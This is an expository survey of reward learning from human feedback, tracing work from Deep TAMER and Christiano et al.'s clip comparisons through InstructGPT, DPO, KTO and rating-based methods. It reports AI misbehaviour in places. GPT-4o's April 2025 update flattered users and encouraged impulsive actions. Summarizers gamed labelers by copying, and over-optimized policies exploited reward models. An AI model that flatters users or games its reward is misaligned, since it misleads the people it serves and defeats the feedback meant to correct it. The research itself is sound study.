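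Warnell and Stone later helped write a survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), that lists Deep TAMER and Deep COACH under evaluative feedback and the comparison method under preferences. Like Knox and Stone, Zhang and colleagues interpret a TAMER trainer's signal as a long-term value, whereas the comparison method learns a reward that the agent still has to add up over time. The Deep TAMER and Christiano et al. papers both describe learning a reward function from people, but the term refers to a different quantity in each.

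### Comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because, in their experience, people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they report no measurements of this. A choice between two clips discards the size of the difference, so they tested whether comparisons are a worse signal to learn from. In one set of runs, the oracle gave the true total reward of a clip, and the reward model learned to predict it by minimizing the squared error.

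Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in scale, which makes their exact values harder to predict than which of two clips is better. On Atari, where the rewards had already been clipped to little more than their sign, results varied a good deal between games, but neither signal was consistently better. Since the oracle never made a mistake, the experiment compares two learning problems but does not test how consistent people are. The setup also differs considerably from Deep TAMER, whose trainers rate live behaviour and whose agent never adds up the predictions.

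Later work suggests that the trouble comes more from predicting raw numbers than from judging one clip at a time. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), White, Wu and colleagues, including Deep TAMER designers Lawhern and Waytowich, asked for ratings in a few classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". The method adapts the scale to the rater by setting the boundaries between classes so that the model uses each class as often as the person did. With simulated answers, ratings in five or six classes beat comparisons on one walking robot. On another, two or three classes beat comparisons, but finer scales made the results worse. Ratings also beat comparisons in some tests with real people, who found them less demanding and less frustrating to give.

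Both kinds of judgement are noisy. In a test with eight people, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that participants often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar true returns, and did not all use the same number of rating classes. The experts in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contradicted the true reward in 12.8% of their pairwise choices. The 10% allowance for random answers implies only 5% wrong answers on clear-cut pairs, because half of random answers are right, but the formula gives a higher error rate for close pairs.

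Such errors can badly hurt training. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained agents with simulated teachers, one of which gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Comparison methods, including a version of Christiano's, often did badly with that teacher. Letting teachers declare a tie or skip a pair, as Christiano's labelers could, was helpful. On a hard walking task, it produced better agents than perfect answers to every question did.

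### What a choice between clips means

Knox and Stone later questioned how to interpret comparisons, as COACH had done for praise. Using the Bradley-Terry formula means assuming that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued that this assumption ignores the state the agent is in when the clip ends.

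Suppose an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the formula predicts a 50% preference for each, although most people would choose the first. Knox and colleagues propose scoring each clip by its regret, which is how much reward the agent's choices lose compared with optimal behaviour. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to return. With these scores, the same kind of formula predicts a 98% preference for the first clip. Knox and colleagues also collected people's choices between clips from a grid world, and regret predicted those choices better than summed reward did.

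Christiano et al. encouraged the summed-reward reading by telling labelers to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. If labelers judge by regret anyway, the reward model learns something close to the optimal advantage, which measures each action against the best available one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm treats that quantity as reward. An agent that had learned this advantage perfectly could choose the action with the highest prediction without looking ahead, which is Deep TAMER's myopic rule.

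### The two signals side by side

Christiano et al. did not include Bowling among their seven Atari games, so their results can't be compared directly with Deep TAMER's. The experimental set-ups still show how differently the two methods use human and machine time.

| | Deep TAMER, Bowling | Christiano and colleagues, Atari |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | The agent's last few seconds of play | Two recorded clips of 1.7 seconds |
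| Number of judgements | About 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Human time | 15 minutes, plus practice | About 5 hours |
| Agent steps | About 18,000 | 50 million |
| What the agent maximizes | The next predicted signal | The discounted sum of predicted rewards |

Warnell and colleagues say that, besides needing a simulator, the comparison method runs on the order of 10 million agent steps while people give feedback, which they say takes extremely powerful hardware. By their count, Deep TAMER needs a few thousand steps. The hardware point is overstated, since Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of an Atari run at about $25, less than the $36 they estimated for the labels. The need for a simulator is more serious, because at the 20 steps a second used for Bowling, 10 million steps would occupy a physical robot for nearly six days without a break.

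Timing matters less when people compare clips. A Deep TAMER trainer has to watch continuously, and the algorithm has to estimate which moment each signal refers to. In Bowling, trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall and pressed the key 2 to 4 seconds after the relevant throw or spin. This probably explains why Deep TAMER's flat window worked better than a curve that gave more weight to the most recent second. A labeler can pause between pairs, and a slow answer still refers to the same two clips. Labelers do have to be available throughout training, though, as the endless Pong rallies showed.

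Using recorded clips solves the problem of reaction time, but some credit assignment remains. An answer does not indicate which of a clip's 25 steps made it better, so the reward model must learn this from many overlapping examples. In this respect, it is closer to the original TAMER, which also fitted only the total of its predictions over a window, than to Deep TAMER, which fits the prediction for every step to the same signal. Longer clips give the labeler more context, and each answer provides more information in total but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips that people could understand without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

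A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, as White and colleagues point out, and it cannot express that both are terrible. A press of a "good" or "bad" key also carries at most one bit, but it rates the behaviour on an absolute scale, which is useful as long as the trainer's standards stay the same. If the trainer becomes stricter, the same behaviour may get a lower rating, whereas a labeler who becomes equally strict about both clips still picks the same one. The labeler's choice can still change if they start to care about different things.

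### Turning live ratings into comparisons

Ji and Chen tested this advantage in Pref-GUIDE, using the live ratings that 50 people had given in the GUIDE study. GUIDE predicts each rating as a number. Pref-GUIDE instead takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover 5 seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs, assuming that a person's standard barely changes in that time. A pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the range. A reward model trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula then guides the agent after the person has left, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek.

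With the 15 people who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, the pairs produced better agents than GUIDE's predicted ratings on all three games. Both reward models used the same human feedback, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the algorithm uses the ratings, which the oracle experiment could not do with real people. The gain shrank when Ji and Chen took pairs from the whole session instead of 5-second windows, as one would expect if people's standards drift during a session. However, nobody in the study compared two clips directly, so we don't know whether direct comparisons from the same people would have been more consistent.

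With all 50 people, Pref-GUIDE did slightly worse than GUIDE on the treasure hunt. Local pairs remove slow drift, but they cannot correct ratings that are careless from one second to the next. Ji and Chen therefore had the 50 reward models vote on every pair and used the degree of agreement as the new label. Agents trained on the votes did best on all three games with either group of people, and on the two harder games they also beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. Much of this advantage may come from the amount of feedback, since each of these agents benefited from 50 people's feedback and each GUIDE agent from one person's. Training a single model on everyone's pairs used just as much feedback. It did better than voting on Bowling but worse on the other two games, where people gave conflicting ratings to similar behaviour.

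## How comparisons became the basis of RLHF for language models

The 2017 comparison method needed a simulator in which an agent could practise for millions of steps. A language model doesn't need one, because it can write any number of answers and a labeler can judge them by reading. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. This makes it good at producing likely text, but likely text is often inaccurate or unhelpful. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI published three papers that used human comparisons to correct this. Paul Christiano is an author of all three.

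### Choosing the best of four

Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both the 2017 paper and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The 2019 team started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labelers read a passage from a book and four possible continuations, then picked the most positive one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. Reading the passage takes time, so offering four options instead of two yields more information per reading.

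The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives a single score, r(x, y), to answer y for prompt x. Training raised the probability of the labelers' choices under this formula:

P(answer b chosen) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))

The probability that a labeler chooses a continuation is modeled as the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If four continuations score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the labeler has a 61% chance of choosing the first. With two continuations, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

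A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then trained the language model to write continuations with high scores. The reward included a penalty for drifting from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here π is the policy in training, ρ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy is 100 times as likely as the original to write some answer, the logarithm is 4.6, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.46 off the score. The penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind that labelers have judged, since the reward model's scores are unreliable on other text.

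Labelers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

Summarization was harder. After the model trained on 60,000 human choices, labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time from the posts and 98% from the articles, and compared with its summaries, labelers slightly preferred those from a simple program that copied the first three sentences. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and they could quickly check a copied sentence for accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the quality they wanted the model to learn was different from what the labelers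 had judged.

### Collecting comparisons in batches

For the summaries, Ziegler's group collected labels throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Labelers preferred the resulting Reddit summaries to those of a model trained only on labels collected beforehand (64% of the time according to the paper's results table, 71% according to its introduction). But a fault in any part of the system stopped the whole system, and by the time the researchers identified a careless labeler, the reward model had often already been trained on that person's answers. They recommended collecting labels in large batches and retraining between batches.

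*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adopted this plan. Christiano led the team, and Amodei was again an author. Labelers read a Reddit post with two summaries and chose the better summary. The researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

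The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage. After a correction for length, people still preferred summaries from the larger feedback model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

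Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a policy is optimized too strongly against a reward model. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker drift penalties and asked labelers to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, even though the predicted reward kept rising. This is the same failure as the endless Pong rallies of 2017, and it is why the penalty is necessary.

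### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any written request and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They cite the 2017 paper as the origin of RLHF. The two papers share two authors, Christiano and Jan Leike, who co-led the 2022 team.

About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. So they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. Finally, PPO trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts, with a drift penalty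 at every token.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, though both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Some of this gain came from imitating the contractors' answers, and the comparisons added more. The labelers who judged the final models had also supplied the training data, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had not. The second group's preferences were similar. Even so, the training labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say the method aligns a model with the preferences of a particular group of people, not with human values in general.

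### Why comparisons carried over

Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent, finely graded numbers, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Stiennon and colleagues cite research on evaluating dialogue systems to support the same choice. Labelers who only have to say which answer is better don't need a common scale. This matters more with 40 contractors than with one trainer.

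Other advantages over Deep TAMER come from working with recorded text. Developers can collect judgements in advance, check them and reuse them whenever they retrain the reward model. As with recorded clips, reaction time doesn't matter, because the labeler judges a finished answer. But ratings of single answers have these advantages too. Stiennon and colleagues mention a 2019 project in which Böhm and co-workers fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred summaries from a system trained with that reward model to those from a system trained on a standard automatic measure.

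Ratings were therefore a workable alternative from the start. Comparisons probably became the standard partly because people who had developed the method for Atari and simulated robots later applied it to text.

### A whole answer as one action

Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment as a bandit environment, meaning a task with a single decision. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The labeler judges the whole answer as one action, but PPO treats each token as a step and receives the score only after the last one, so some credit assignment remains within the answer.

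The reward model is much like TAMER's H if we treat the prompt, with any earlier conversation, as the state s and the answer as the action a. Like H(s, a), the score r(x, y) predicts how much a person will approve of that action in that state. The policy is also myopic from one turn of a conversation to the next, because training maximizes only the current answer's score. Deep TAMER's Bowling agent could choose an action by comparing its predictions for four actions, but a language model has too many possible answers for that, so it needs PPO to learn a policy that produces high-scoring ones.

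The reward model's scores have no fixed zero, unlike a trainer's +1 and −1. This was also true in the 2017 method, but with language models the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than other answers to the same prompt, but not necessarily that it is good.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, by Knox, Stone and others, questions the myopic choice of setting γ to 0 between a chatbot's turns, which it says developers make without explaining why. If the scores are rewards, a chatbot should add them up over a conversation, as reinforcement learning normally does. The labels can't show which γ is right, because the summed reward of a single step is the same whatever γ is.

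Suppose a user asks a vague question, and the chatbot can either guess what they mean or ask for clarification. Asking is of little use in itself, but it leads to a better answer on the next turn. A myopic chatbot will ask too few questions if the labeler judges only the immediate benefit. But if the labeler judges by regret, the learned score is the optimal advantage, which already takes the next turn into account, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct. Knox and Stone defended TAMER's myopia in nearly the same way in 2008, arguing that a trainer judges an action with its consequences in mind.

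The human evidence for the regret model comes from a simple delivery game on a grid. Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the game's rewards, then collected 1,812 choices from them. The regret model assigned an average probability of about 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. (These averages are geometric means calculated from the reported losses.) The difference is real but modest. Applying the regret model to chatbots is an argument by analogy, since a labeler who reads one answer has to imagine how the conversation would continue.

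The interpretation would matter in practice if developers began to add up scores over a conversation. This would be harmless with a perfect estimate of the optimal advantage, because the best action in every state would score zero and prolonging the task would gain nothing. But a learned estimate contains errors, which can produce a loop of actions with a positive total, like Knox and Stone's praise loops. The researchers ran 1,080 grid-world simulations to compare adding up the scores with choosing the highest-scoring action. The results differed in 75 simulations. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict the better method from the total score of the best loop and whether the task was supposed to end.

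### The return of single ratings

Scalar judgements later came back into use, this time for training language models. People rate answers from a fixed version of a chatbot, and developers store the ratings for a later round of training. A Deep TAMER trainer, by contrast, sees the agent change within seconds and can respond to the change.

By then, many researchers had also stopped training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on comparisons between two answers. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces each answer's score with β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Training increases this score for the preferred answer relative to the other.

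Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the pairs as well. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only single answers with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". It takes its name from the psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses from a reference point. The value of a desirable answer is:

v = λσ(β(r − z₀))

Here r is log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), z₀ is the average of r over the policy's own answers, λ is a weight, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. For an undesirable answer, r and z₀ are swapped. Training maximizes the total value, so desirable answers become more likely relative to the average and undesirable ones less likely. The difference r − z₀ has the same form as COACH's advantage because it subtracts the policy's own average. In COACH the trainer is supposed to make that adjustment, but here the algorithm makes it and the label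 stays the same.

The S-curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer far from the average has little effect on training. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also prevent the model from learning correct ones that are difficult.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, switching one model from DPO to KTO raised its score from 40 to 53.5. A simpler method that gave every preferred answer +1 and every rejected one −1 also performed about as well as DPO, except on the largest model.

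Most of the data had started as comparisons, though. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable. To check whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers in one test and kept only one answer per prompt in another. KTO still beat DPO in both. But each label still depended on whether the answer had won a comparison, so these tests don't show how well KTO learns when people judge answers one at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback already consists of such individual judgments, and expect DPO to do better when the feedback consists of clean, consistent comparisons.

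### Ratings and comparisons on the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained some reward models on the ratings and others on the preferences, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must pick the better of two answers.

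| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to show that either kind of data is better, even though the test consists of comparisons. A further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1.

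Ratings and comparisons contain somewhat different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also tried to derive preferences from the ratings in early experiments, but the results were poor. Pref-GUIDE had succeeded at this with continuous ratings, which rarely tie, whereas a five-point scale hides many small differences.

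Annotators' agreement on the comparisons was only moderate at first (0.49, where 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner. Comparisons can therefore be inconsistent even though they avoid a numerical scale.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

Unlike Wang's annotators, a chatbot's users are not paid to follow written guidelines. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

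According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

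A thumbs-up records whether a user liked one answer at the time, but flattery that pleases a user can harm them later. If users don't account for that harm, the argument that a myopic agent can rely on human approval fails. OpenAI's pre-release checks had a similar weakness. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

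This is not clear evidence against scalar ratings in general, because OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Comparisons might not have prevented the problem either, since a user can prefer the more flattering of two answers, just as Ziegler's labelers preferred copied summaries.

### Comparisons among other signals

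In OpenAI's account, the training process is more varied than InstructGPT's, which used a single reward model. The company first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI does not say how much weight each signal gets or which of them come from human comparisons.

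A program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests, so rewards for these tasks don't require a labeler or a model of human judgement. This doesn't work for advice or style, where the quality of an answer is a matter of opinion.

Another language model can also supply the judgement. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-written ratings, and used GPT-4 to judge many of their results. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that general-purpose models were weaker judges than specialized reward models. GPT-4o scored 86.7 on RewardBench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.2, though both models are now old.

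Researchers are still developing ways to learn from stored preferences, both with and without pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO's approach to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. *SLIME* (2026) proposes another way to train a policy on preferences and treats DPO and KTO as established methods.
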